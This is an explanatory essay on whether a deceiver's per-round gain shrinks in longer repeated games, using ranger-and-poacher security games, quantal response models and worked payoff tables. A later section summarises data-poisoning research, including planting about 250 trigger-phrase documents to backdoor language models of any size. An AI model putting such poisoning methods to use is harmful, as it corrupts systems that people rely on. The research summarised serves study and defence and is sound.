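# Game length and the per-round payoff from deception in repeated games

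## What does it mean for deception to pay less per round?

In a repeated game, the same players play one game many times, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. The number of rounds is called the horizon, written T. Repetition lets players learn about one another, and a player who knows that the other is learning can take that into account. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pool shark, who plays badly at first, then plays well once the opponent agrees to play for money. The shark gives up something early to teach the opponent something false, and gains from it later. Below, the manipulator is the player who deceives in this way, and the learner is the opponent, whose play depends on what it has observed. Whether the manipulator's average gain per round grows or shrinks as the game gets longer depends on several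 things, starting with how "gain" is defined.

### A ranger and a poacher

Much of the work on this kind of deception concerns wildlife patrols. A ranger cannot guard every site, so the ranger spreads patrols at random, and a poacher picks a site to raid. De Nittis and Trovò (2016), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, set out the standard payoffs. If the ranger guards a site with probability x, a poacher who goes there expects

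x × (payoff from meeting a patrol) + (1 − x) × (payoff from getting away).

In an invented example with two sites, the ranger guards the north with probability 0.6 and the south with probability 0.4. In the north, the poacher gets 8 for escaping and −2 for meeting a patrol. In the south, he gets 5 and −5. His expected payoff is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 8 = 2 in the north and 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 5 = 1 in the south. Going north is therefore the myopic best response, the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round, ignoring later rounds.

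A one-round model fits poaching badly. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers strike often, spend little effort on surveillance before each strike, and leave enough attack data for rangers to estimate how they choose their sites. A ranger who uses those data is a learner. In Nguyen and Sinha's *Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (2023), the ranger at each step fits a model of the poacher to all past patrols and attacks, then sends out the patrol that would do best against that model. The poacher responds, and the new attacks go into the next fit. In a simulation in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020), the ranger starts with no information about the poachers and has only noisy observations of where they struck.

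The models that rangers fit usually allow for mistakes. Boundedly rational play favours better actions but does not always choose the best one, and the most common model of it is quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, carried over into game theory from the statistics of individual choice. In its usual form (the logit or "softmax" form), the probability that the poacher picks site i, with expected payoff Uᵢ, is

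P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the sites. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the poacher picks every site equally often, and as λ grows the formula approaches the best response. With 2 in the north and 1 in the south, a poacher with λ = 0.2 goes north 55% of the time, one with λ = 1 goes north 73% of the time, and one with λ = 2 goes north 88% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as replacing best responses with better responses, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones. If the south were worse by 3 instead of 1, the poacher with λ = 1 would go there about 5% of the time instead of 27%.

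A ranger can also use the formula to estimate λ from a poacher's record. If the poacher raids the north 73 times out of 100, the estimate is close to 1. But a perfectly rational poacher can produce the same record on purpose, so the ranger can't tell from it whether the other 27 raids were mistakes. Nguyen and Sinha study this deception, in which the attacker pretends to be boundedly rational so that the ranger fits the wrong model and patrols badly later. Each time this poacher raids the south, he gives up 1, the difference in payoff between the two sites. This loss from pretending is the payoff a manipulator gives up in a round by not playing the myopic best response.

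### What a player can get by commitment

To measure what deception adds, we need to know what the manipulator could have earned without it, and the idea of commitment helps to answer that. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains commitment with a two-by-two game, recast here as a game between a poacher and a ranger. The poacher has snares in the north, which earn him 2 in any round when the ranger patrols the south. He earns 1 more if he spends the round in the north, wherever the ranger goes. The ranger earns 1 for patrolling the site where the poacher is. In each cell below, the poacher's payoff comes first.

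| | Ranger patrols north | Ranger patrols south |
|---|---|---|
| Poacher goes north | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Poacher goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the poacher does better in the north wherever the ranger goes. The ranger can work this out and goes north too, so the poacher gets 1. This is the game's only equilibrium. If the poacher could make a binding, public commitment to go south, the ranger would follow and the poacher would get 2. The poacher would do better still by committing to a mixed strategy (a fixed set of probabilities). If the poacher commits to going north 49% of the time and south 51%, the ranger still prefers the south, and the poacher averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of going north rises toward one half, the average payoff approaches 2.5. This limit is the poacher's Stackelberg value, the best per-round payoff from committing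 openly to a fixed mixed strategy to which the opponent best responds.

Poachers do not make binding announcements, and Conitzer notes that a non-binding one would fail because the poacher would still have an incentive to go north. Repetition removes the need for a binding announcement. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, observes that when a leader plays the same mixed strategy in every round, the environment is stable, and any no-regret learner (roughly, one that in the long run does about as well as its best single action) comes to best respond. So a poacher with enough rounds can average close to 2.5 without misleading anyone.

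At an exact half-and-half split the ranger is indifferent, and the figure of 2.5 assumes that an indifferent ranger goes south. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) treats this favourable tie-breaking as part of the benchmark's definition, not as a prediction of what any learner will do. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) computed a defender's optimal commitment in two versions of a cybersecurity game and then tested it against a nearly rational attacker. The usual tie rule had overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in one version and roughly seventeen in the other. The Stackelberg value may therefore be more than an honest player could get against an error-prone learner.

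### Total gain and its two parts

The total gain, G(T), is the manipulator's total payoff over T rounds minus its total payoff under a stated benchmark without manipulation. The per-round gain is G(T) divided by T. Whatever the benchmark, the total splits in two:

G(T) = later benefit − cost of pretending.

The loss from pretending is the total payoff, over all rounds, that the manipulator gave up by not playing the myopic best response. The later benefit is the sum, over all rounds, of the payoff the myopic best response would have earned against the misled learner minus the benchmark payoff for that round.

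Suppose, for example, that the ranger in the snare game patrols whichever site the poacher has visited more often so far, and the south when the counts are equal. In this game, that rule amounts to "follow the leader", which plays whatever would have done best against the opponent's past actions and is the learner that Ahmadi and colleagues study most. If the poacher alternates between south and north, starting in the south, the north count never exceeds the south count. The ranger therefore patrols the south in every round, and the poacher earns 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. (A ranger who fitted a quantal response model after each pair of rounds would estimate λ = 0, which describes a poacher who chooses each site with equal probability.) Over an even number of rounds, T, the poacher averages 2.5. Each trip south earns 1 less than going north would have in that round, so pretending loses the poacher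 T/2 in total.

How large is the gain? The table gives three answers, all for the same visits and the same ranger.

| Benchmark for the poacher | Total under the benchmark | G(T) | Per round, T = 4 | Per round, T = 8 | Per round, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic play (always north) | T + 2 | 1.5T − 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Equilibrium play (both go north) | T | 1.5T | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
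| Best openly announced mixed strategy | 2.5T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deception's per-round gain over myopic play grows as the game gets longer, because the myopic poacher catches the ranger in the wrong place only in the first round, and that round counts for less of the average. The per-round gain over equilibrium play is the same at any length. Deception gains nothing over open commitment, and a better order of visits would hardly help, since no sequence against this ranger beats 2.5T by more than half a point in total.

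### Which benchmark to use

Ahmadi and colleagues choose the last of these. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy, and their "deception bonus" is whatever the best sequence of actions earns beyond T times the Stackelberg payoff. Although randomising hides a player's next action, they don't count it as deception because it doesn't make anyone believe something false. They add that a player who had to announce each action in advance would be open to exploitation in many games of pure conflict. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) also treats the Stackelberg value as the natural benchmark for standard repeated games. Under Hartline's definition, a learning algorithm is manipulable only if, in some game, a leader can gain an amount above the Stackelberg value that does not vanish.

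The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion drawn from an example. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which a player who best responds in every round earns 1 per round, while a player who alternates between two actions earns nothing in one round and B in the next, where B can be arbitrarily large. A player who openly committed to a nearly even mixture of the same two actions would also average almost B/2, so hardly any of the gain from alternating is a deception bonus. The example does show that looking only one round ahead can greatly reduce a player's payoff.

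Nguyen and Sinha use a different comparison. In their non-manipulative case, both players follow a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the *ranger* leads and the poacher best responds, with ties going the ranger's way. The poacher's payoff in this case equals its own Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn by leading, in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and commitment neither helps nor hurts. The two can differ in other games. Conitzer explains that a leader never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, given favourable ties, and reports that in security games, under a minor assumption, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. The poacher therefore earns no more in the ranger-led case than by leading, so a gain over the ranger-led case may include some payoff that the poacher could have had by open commitment.

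Either baseline can be appropriate, depending on the question. A park service that wants to know what it risks by learning from attack data instead of running a fixed patrol should compare with the ranger-led equilibrium. Someone who wants to know what the false belief itself is worth should compare with open commitment. The only problem is comparing a per-round gain measured against one baseline with a per-round gain measured against the other.

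### Why the growth of the total matters

Even if the benchmark is settled, a finding that the per-round payoff from deception is smaller in a longer game leaves open what happens as the game gets longer still. The three formulas below for the total gain are made up to illustrate the possibilities.

| Total gain G(T) | Per round, T = 4 | Per round, T = 8 | Per round, T = 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
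| 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2√T | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 + 0.5T | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the deception works only once. The manipulator gains 6 in the opening rounds and nothing after that, so a longer game spreads the same 6 over more rounds. In the second, the manipulator keeps gaining for as long as the game lasts, but more and more slowly. In the third, the manipulator gains 2 at the start plus 0.5 in every round. In all three cases, the average gain per round is lower over eight rounds than over four, but it approaches zero in only the first two as the game gets longer.

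The average gain per round falls whenever new rounds add less than the average so far, even if they still add a lot. Going from four rounds to eight adds nothing to the total in the first game, about 0.41 per extra round in the second, and 0.5 per extra round in the third. A manipulator in the third game therefore has good reason to want a longer one, even though the gain per round falls.

Ahmadi and colleagues found steady growth of the third kind in randomly generated games with three actions for each player. The average deception bonus against follow the leader grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

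These patterns are hard to tell apart in short games. At eight rounds, the second and third totals are 5.7 and 6, a gap that ordinary variation between games could easily hide, but at a hundred rounds they are 20 and 52. Nguyen and Sinha found that the attacker earned less per step in the longer of two games, but those games had only four and eight steps.

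## What did the four-step and eight-step security games show?

Nguyen and Sinha found the drop in per-step payoff between four-step and eight-step games by simulating an attacker who plans a whole sequence of attacks against a defender who learns from them. Each step is one round, in which the attacker can launch up to 50 attacks. The targets are abstract and their payoffs random, but the defender follows the same routine as PAWS, a system that plans ranger patrols in several national parks.

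### How the game works

At each step, the defender, like the ranger described earlier, fits a behaviour model to all past patrols and attacks, then sends out the patrol that does best against it. The defender fits the model by choosing the parameters, θ, that minimise a loss function. If the model is quantal response, the defender chooses the λ that makes the recorded attacks most likely. *Sequential Manipulative Attacks in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes this choice of λ.

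A patrol is a list of coverage probabilities, one for each target. Its value to the defender is the sum, over all targets, of the predicted probability of an attack times the defender's expected payoff if that target is attacked. There is no record in the first step, so the defender can play the equilibrium patrol.

The attacker is perfectly rational and, in the basic version, knows which model the defender fits. Write zₜₙ for the number of attacks on target n in step t, xₜₙ for the coverage there, and Uₙ for the attacker's expected payoff from one attack. The attacker chooses all the z's to

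maximise Σₜ Σₙ zₜₙ × Uₙ(xₜₙ),

subject to three conditions:

- θₜ is the best fit to all patrols and attacks before step t
- xₜ is the defender's best patrol given θₜ
- the attacks in each step are whole numbers that add up to at most K (50 in the experiments).

Only the last condition directly limits the attacker. The other two describe the defender, and the problem includes them because every attack changes what the defender will later believe and do.

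### How the attacker finds a plan

Nguyen and Sinha let the attack numbers take fractional values and improve the plan by small adjustments. For each target and step, they work out how the attacker's total payoff would change with slightly more attacks there. For target n in step s, the change per extra attack is

Uₙ(xₛₙ) + Σₜ Σₘ zₜₘ × (Pₘ − Rₘ) × ∂xₜₘ/∂zₛₙ,

where the sums run over the later steps t and all targets m, and Pₘ and Rₘ are the attacker's payoffs at target m from meeting a patrol and from getting away. The term before the plus sign is the immediate payoff. The rest is the effect on later patrols: since Pₘ is lower than Rₘ, the attacker gains when an extra attack now draws coverage away from targets that it plans to hit later. In the last step there are no later patrols to influence, so the best plan ends with a myopic best response.

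The hard part is ∂xₜₘ/∂zₛₙ, the change in a later patrol caused by one more attack now. The attack changes the fitted parameters θ, which change the patrol, but no formula gives either effect directly. The attacker therefore simulates the defender's calculations. In the simulation, the defender starts from a random patrol, then repeatedly moves a little in the direction that raises its payoff and returns to the nearest patrol that its resources allow. Each of these moves has a derivative. By multiplying and adding the derivatives, the attacker can calculate how the final patrol would have differed if θ had been slightly different. The same method gives the effect of an attack on θ.

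An attack in step 1 changes the defender's fit in step 2, and therefore the patrol in that step. That patrol then becomes part of the record that the defender fits in step 3. The calculation therefore has to go through the steps in order and include the influence of every earlier attack.

After each adjustment, the attacker scales the plan back to at most 50 attacks per step, and it stops adjusting when further changes no longer help. The resulting plan is a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it, though a very different plan might be better. To reduce the risk of missing a better plan, Nguyen and Sinha start the search from several points and keep the best result.

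### The three behaviour models

The defender uses one of three models. Each gives every target a score and uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into attack probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. In quantal response (QR), the score is λ times the expected payoff.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed that people may not calculate expected payoffs at all. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), uses a weighted sum of the numbers that a player sees:

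score = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The choices of 33 people in ten games were used to estimate SUQR's weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. In a test on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of the sets, and QR's did in 8%.

The two models can give different predictions about which target is more popular. In the earlier example with two sites, the north is worth more per raid (2 against 1) but is more heavily guarded (0.6 against 0.4). Under QR, the poacher goes north more often whenever λ is above zero. With the SUQR weights above, the heavier guard in the north deters him more than the higher reward attracts him. The scores are −3.25 for the north and −2.84 for the south, so he goes south 60% of the time.

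Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), found a problem with SUQR when they fitted it to the first round of an online poaching game. The weight on coverage came out positive, as if players preferred well-guarded places. A defender who believed this would do best with a fixed patrol, leaving some places permanently open. Kar and colleagues suspected that people misjudge probabilities, so they replaced the coverage p in the score with

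f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, as in one of their fits, a 20% chance of meeting a patrol counts as 12% and an 80% chance as 92%. With this change, the weight on coverage became negative, as expected. Their full model, SHARP, also makes a target more or less attractive depending on whether past attacks on it or similar targets succeeded. Nguyen and Sinha describe SHARP only as SUQR with probability weighting added.

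### What the attacker gained

Nguyen and Sinha generated 60 games, ten at each of six levels of conflict, from zero-sum games to games in which the two players' payoffs are unrelated. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 10, and penalties were random numbers between −10 and 0. In the main experiments, the defender had enough resources to cover half the targets (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022, a longer version of the paper in *The Art of Manipulation*). They compared games with 12, 20 and 28 targets and with four and eight steps. The attacker assumed that the defender used one of the three models, and the defender actually used one of the same three, which made nine pairings.

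The table gives the attacker's average payoff per step (apparently also averaged over the attacks within a step) for 12 targets and four steps.

| Attacker assumes | Defender uses | Attacker's payoff per step | Gain over equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR | QR | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| QR | SUQR | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| QR | SHARP | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| No manipulation | Equilibrium patrol | 0.03 | 0 |

Knowing the defender's model matters a great deal, but in these games the attacker still gained when it guessed the model wrong. The defender lost heavily from manipulation either way. In every pairing, the attacker also wrongly assumed that the defender searched for patrols by gradient steps, when the defender used a different optimisation method.

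Manipulation can also leave the attacker worse off than not manipulating. This happened in the 12-target games, over both four and eight steps, when the attacker planned against SHARP but the defender used QR. The attacker lost payoff by pretending, and the defender didn't make the patrol mistakes that were supposed to make up for the loss. Nguyen and Sinha cite research on attacks against machine-learning systems, where complex models are sensitive to noise and make poor substitutes for an unknown target. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model should assume a simple one.

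### What happened in the longer games

The attacker's average payoff per step was lower in the eight-step games than in the four-step games. Nguyen and Sinha conclude that deception has less impact in the longer term. They suggest this is because the attacker has to give up some immediate payoff at every step to keep up the pretence, and because attacks late in a long game have less influence on what the defender learns.

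In the benchmark, both players repeat the same equilibrium at every step, so its average doesn't depend on the length of the game. Any fall in the attacker's payoff per step is therefore also a fall in the per-round gain. Nguyen and Sinha plot the eight-step averages but don't report the size of the drop. When the attacker correctly assumed QR, it gained 1.00 per step over four steps, or 4 in total, so the extra four steps added to the total unless the eight-step average fell to 0.5 or below. Results for only two short horizons can't show whether the per-round gain would level off or shrink to zero in a longer game.

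### An example in which deception never weakens

The average can fall even if deception works equally well throughout the game. In the earlier two-site example, suppose one ranger guards one site at a time. She loses 8 when the poacher escapes in the north, 5 when he escapes in the south, and nothing when she catches him. In equilibrium she guards the north 65% of the time, and a raid on either site is worth 1.5 to the poacher.

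If the ranger believes that the poacher chooses sites at random (λ = 0), her best patrol is to always guard the north, because she loses more when he escapes there. The poacher then gets 5 from every raid in the south. If he sends all his raids there, her next estimate of λ will be very high and she will go back to the equilibrium patrol. But if he sends 45% of them north, where she always catches him, her estimate stays near 0.03 and she keeps guarding the north. He then averages 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.85 per raid. In the last step he has no reason to pretend, so he sends every raid south and gets 5 from each.

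Suppose the ranger plays the equilibrium patrol in step 1. Both sites then give the poacher the same payoff, so she learns nothing about λ from the raids and starts step 2 with a guess of λ = 0. An honest poacher, who plays the myopic best response at every step, gets 5 per raid in step 2 and 1.5 per raid in each of the remaining steps. The table compares his payoffs with those of the deceptive poacher.

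| | T = 4 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if both play equilibrium | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Total for honest poacher, learning ranger | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Total for pretending poacher, learning ranger | 10.2 | 17.6 |
| Per-round gain from pretending, over equilibrium | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Per-round gain from pretending, over honest play | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The poacher's average gain per round over equilibrium falls by a third in the longer game, even though the ranger makes the same mistake in every step after the first and late raids fool her as well as early ones. The average falls because the poacher can collect 5 without pretending only once, at the end, and a longer game spreads that payoff over more steps. The average gain levels off at 0.35. Repeatedly giving up payoff to pretend could therefore explain the drop that Nguyen and Sinha found, even if late attacks influenced the defender as much as early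 ones.

The pretending poacher's gain per round over honest play rises from the four-step game to the eight-step game. Much of the pretending poacher's gain over equilibrium comes from the ranger's bad first guess, which would also have benefited an honest poacher.

### How much of the gain comes from deception?

In the 2023 experiment, Nguyen and Sinha used the equilibrium benchmark, so the gains they measured may come partly from mistakes the defender would have made even against an honest attacker.

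Such mistakes can be large. In the online game that Kar and colleagues ran, an average of 38 people played poachers over five rounds, in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Each player made one attack per round, so nobody had much influence over the fitted model or much reason to mislead it. Even so, on one map, a defender who learned with a version of SUQR scored −5.26 in the second round. Maximin, a cautious patrol that ignores the data and does as well as possible in the worst case, scored −0.18, and SHARP scored −0.10. On another map, the SUQR defender needed all five rounds to overtake maximin in total payoff.

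The problem is probably smaller for QR than for the other two models. QR can represent a perfectly rational attacker with a very high λ, and a defender that uses it will then patrol much as in equilibrium. SUQR and SHARP generally can't represent such an attacker, because they only add coverage, rewards and penalties together, while expected payoff multiplies coverage by the rewards and penalties. A defender that uses SUQR or SHARP may therefore keep making mistakes against an honest, rational attacker, however much data it collects.

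*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) gives better evidence that deception itself raises the attacker's payoff, though only in a game where the defender learns once. It compared a deceptive attacker with an honest one against the same kind of learning defender. The defender fitted QR to a record that also contained attacks by a second, boundedly rational attacker. On average, over more than 3,000 games for each setting, the deceptive attacker earned much more than the honest one and pushed the defender's estimate of λ very low.

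The 2021 version of the repeated game also used an honest attacker as its benchmark, one who plays the myopic best response at every step. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* that most earlier work on learning in security games assumed such attackers. The 2021 experiment was smaller, with 30 games per setting, 8 to 16 targets, and QR as the only model. The attacker gained from manipulation in both the four-step and eight-step games.

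### Does the drop depend on the number of patrols?

Nguyen and Sinha described their 2021 results on game length as mixed. The attacker earned less per step in the longer games when the defender could cover half the targets, but this pattern did not hold when the defender could cover only 30% of them.

The 2022 version repeated the 30% condition with all three models and 60 games. Nguyen and Sinha report that the overall trends resembled those at 50%, but they don't discuss game length separately. They find that manipulation had less effect at 30% and give two reasons. A defender with fewer resources has fewer possible patrols, so there is less for the attacker to influence. Thin coverage also raises the payoff from attacking the best target, so the attacker gives up more by pretending.

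If pretending sacrifices more of the attacker's payoff at 30%, repeating it should hurt the attacker there too, so it's not obvious why longer games would lower its average payoff at 50% but not at 30%. With 30 random games per setting, chance may account for some of the difference. The drop at eight steps is less well established than the finding that manipulation benefits the attacker.

### Did the attacker find the best plans?

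The search may also have contributed to the drop. With 12 targets, a four-step plan contains 48 numbers and an eight-step plan contains 96. Nguyen and Sinha ran the search from five starting points, with about 30 adjustments each, and kept the best local optimum. If the search falls further short of the true optimum in longer games, the average payoff will fall even when the best possible plan earns just as much per step.

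Prediction errors can also grow larger in the longer games. The attacker's simulation of the defender is never exact, and a small error about the patrol in step 2 changes the record the defender learns from in every later step. If the attacker sticks to a plan made at the start, its predictions could be further off after eight steps than after four.

Researchers could check for a weak search by giving the attacker two new starting points for the eight-step search. One is its four-step plan with the honest final step replaced by whatever best continues the pretence. The other is the unchanged four-step plan followed by four honest steps. If either led to a higher payoff than the five original starting points, the published average for eight steps would be too low. In very small games, researchers could try every possible plan.

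### What would a better test look like?

A better test would run the same games at many lengths, such as 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and report the total gain, the average gain and the payoff at each step. The step-by-step payoffs would show whether the attacker earns less in the middle of a long game or whether the profit from its last step is just averaged over more rounds. The test would also compare the attacker with both an honest attacker facing the same learning defender and the equilibrium benchmark.

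The test should also vary the number of attacks per step. In the existing experiments, an eight-step game gives the defender twice as many steps and up to twice as many attacks to learn from, so their effects can't be separated. Eight steps with 25 attacks each would produce as much data as four steps with 50.

Finally, researchers could change how much the defender remembers. If the defender fitted its model only to the last three steps, a late attack would influence the model as much as an early one, while the attacker would still have to give up some payoff to keep up the pretence. If the average payoff were still lower over eight steps than over four, the fading influence of late attacks could not fully explain the drop.

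## Why might a deceptive act be worth less later in the game?

Nguyen and Sinha's two reasons for the drop in payoff per step, the repeated cost of pretending and the weaker influence of late attacks, both concern single acts, and the average over a whole game need not follow them. To check whether it does, start with the value of one deceptive act in round t of a game with T rounds:

Σₛ (shift in the learner's estimate in round s) × (value of that shift to the manipulator) − cost of pretending,

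where the sum runs over the later rounds, from t + 1 to T. The expression contains four forces that can make an act less worthwhile:

- Recurring cost: the manipulator pays the cost of pretending again for every act, however little the act achieves.
- Dilution: one more observation moves the estimate less when the learner already has a long record.
- Fewer remaining rounds: a late act has less time to earn back its cost.
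- Saturation: if the learner is already making its worst possible mistake, misleading it further is worth nothing.

### A model with the first three forces

The following model is invented for illustration. In each round, the manipulator either plays honestly or pretends, and pretending reduces its payoff by c. The learner's estimate is the share of past rounds in which the manipulator pretended, and it starts at zero. In every round, the manipulator earns κ times the estimate. A manipulator that always plays honestly earns nothing, so the totals below are gains over honest play against the same learner.

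In round s the learner has s − 1 observations, so a single act shifts the estimate by 1/(s − 1). An act in round t is therefore worth

κ × [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)] − c,

or roughly κ ln(T/t) − c.

With κ and c set to 1, pretending in round 1 of a five-round game leaves four rounds in which to collect and earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 before the cost. Pretending in round 4 of an eight-round game also leaves four rounds, but dilution reduces the earnings to 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.76. In a sixteen-round game, pretending in round 4 earns 1.48, because twelve rounds are left instead of four.

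Pretending is worthwhile until about round T·e^(−c/κ), which here is 37% of the way through the game. In an eight-round game, the best plan is to pretend three times and then stop.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator pretends? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Learner's estimate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Payoff after cost | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

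The total is 2.28, or 0.28 per round. The same calculation gives 0.21 per round in a four-round game and 0.33 in a sixteen-round game. Summing κ ln(T/t) − c over the rounds in which pretending is worthwhile gives about κT·e^(−c/κ), so the per-round gain approaches κ·e^(−c/κ) as T grows, or 0.37 in this example.

So the per-round gain rises with the length of the game, even though the model includes a recurring cost, dilution and a shrinking number of remaining rounds.

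### Why the average rises when late acts are worth less

Within a game, each deceptive act is worth less than the one before, but lengthening the game makes every act worth more. When the game doubles from eight rounds to sixteen, pretending in round 1, 2 or 3 earns about 0.7 more because the false record lasts eight more rounds. The number of worthwhile acts also doubles, from three to six.

The average levels off because this learner responds only to proportions. If the manipulator pretends for the first 37 rounds out of 100, or the first 370 out of 1,000, the estimate follows almost the same path on a different timescale, so the payoff per round is almost the same. It is slightly lower in shorter games because pretending in round 1 lowers the manipulator's payoff when the learner has no false belief to exploit yet. With κ and c at 1, the total gain is close to 0.37T − 0.7, and a longer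 game spreads the 0.7 loss over more rounds.

This model makes the simplifying assumption that the deceiver loses the same amount each time he pretends. In the earlier example of the ranger who guards one site at a time, the poacher loses nothing by raiding the north while she plays the equilibrium patrol, because both sites yield 1.5. Once he has fooled her into always guarding the north, he loses 7 with each raid there, since he gets −2 instead of the 5 he could get in the south. If the loss grew with the learner's mistake, the long-run average would be lower, but it would still level off because the loss would depend only on proportions.

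The model also assumes that a small shift in the estimate produces a small shift in the learner's behavior, but a learner that always picks a single best action can behave quite differently. In a game constructed by Ahmadi and colleagues, the manipulator chooses left or right. The learner can guess the choice, winning 1 from the manipulator if correct and losing 1 if wrong, or sit out for a tiny payment. Like the ranger in the snare game, the learner follows the leader.

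Suppose the manipulator alternates, starting with right. After every second round, the learner has seen left and right equally often, so it sits out the next round. The manipulator goes right in that round, where it gets 0 either way. The learner then guesses that the manipulator will go right again, but the manipulator goes left and wins 1. A single observation breaks the tie as easily in round 1,001 as in round 3, so the trick works just as well when the history is long. The manipulator averages about half a point per round, while the best openly announced mixed strategy would earn nothing.

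Ahmadi and colleagues, who found steady growth in random games, also used a learner that drew on the full record. The bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with unrelated payoffs, but it grew roughly linearly in both.

### How fast does a long record dilute new data?

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a machine-learning system's training data, measures dilution directly. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that averages past network traffic and flags any request farther from the average than a certain distance, called the radius. The attacker sends requests just inside the radius, all in the same direction, so that each one moves the average a little closer to the malicious request that the attacker wants accepted.

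If the detector starts with n clean requests and keeps every request in its average at full weight, i attack requests can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it instead keeps the weight of the record fixed at n requests, each attack request moves the average by 1/n of a radius, however many came before. The table shows how many attack requests are needed when n is 100.

| Distance moved | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps a fixed record |
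|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 172 | 100 |
| 3 radii | about 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 radii | about 14,741 | 500 |

Dilution therefore greatly increases the number of observations an attacker must add to cause a large shift, but barely affects a small one. The effect depends on the number of new observations relative to the number already there. Kloft and Laskov also ran attacks on real web traffic, starting from 250 clean requests. The attacks needed so few additions that even the bound for a detector with unlimited memory was almost a straight line.

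When a defender starts with no data, like Nguyen and Sinha's, dilution is strongest at the very start because the defender's record doubles between step 2 and step 3. A learner with an existing honest record is harder to influence at first. If the learner in the model above started with ten honest observations, even a deceiver who pretended in round 1 would not gain back what it gave up in a game of fewer than 20 rounds, so deception would be worthwhile only in a longer game.

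Dilution also requires honest observations to count against the false lesson, and sometimes they don't. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data containing a few documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model, 250 documents were enough, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest, with little effect on the attack.

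Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Another possible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so they offer little evidence against the false lesson. They may still have some effect. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack.

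*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found, by contrast, that a model's loss of quality on ordinary text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. A fixed number of bad documents should therefore do less harm to the model's general ability as the data set grows.

A poacher might deceive a ranger by avoiding the south only after heavy rain. His honest raids in dry weather will dilute the false record if she pools all the raids, but not if she fits a separate model for wet days.

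### A learner that forgets old data

Many learners give more weight to recent observations. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) contrasts two versions of fictitious play, a standard rule in which each player best responds to an estimate of the other's strategy. The classic version weights all past observations equally, while the geometric version gives more weight to recent ones.

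Suppose the learner in the model gives weight α to the newest observation and 1 − α to its previous estimate. A deceptive act then shifts the next estimate by α, the one after by α(1 − α), and so on. In a long game these shifts add up to 1, so an act in round t is worth

κ × [1 − (1 − α)^(T − t)] − c.

The gain from a deceptive act is close to κ − c in every round except the last few, because an act in round 900 moves the estimate as much as one in round 9. The manipulator therefore keeps pretending until the end is near, and the average gain per round approaches κ − c as the game gets longer.

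The table compares the two learners when κ is 2, c is 1 and the forgetful learner gives half the weight to the newest observation.

| Per-round gain | T = 4 | T = 8 | T = 16 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner averages everything | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Learner forgets | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

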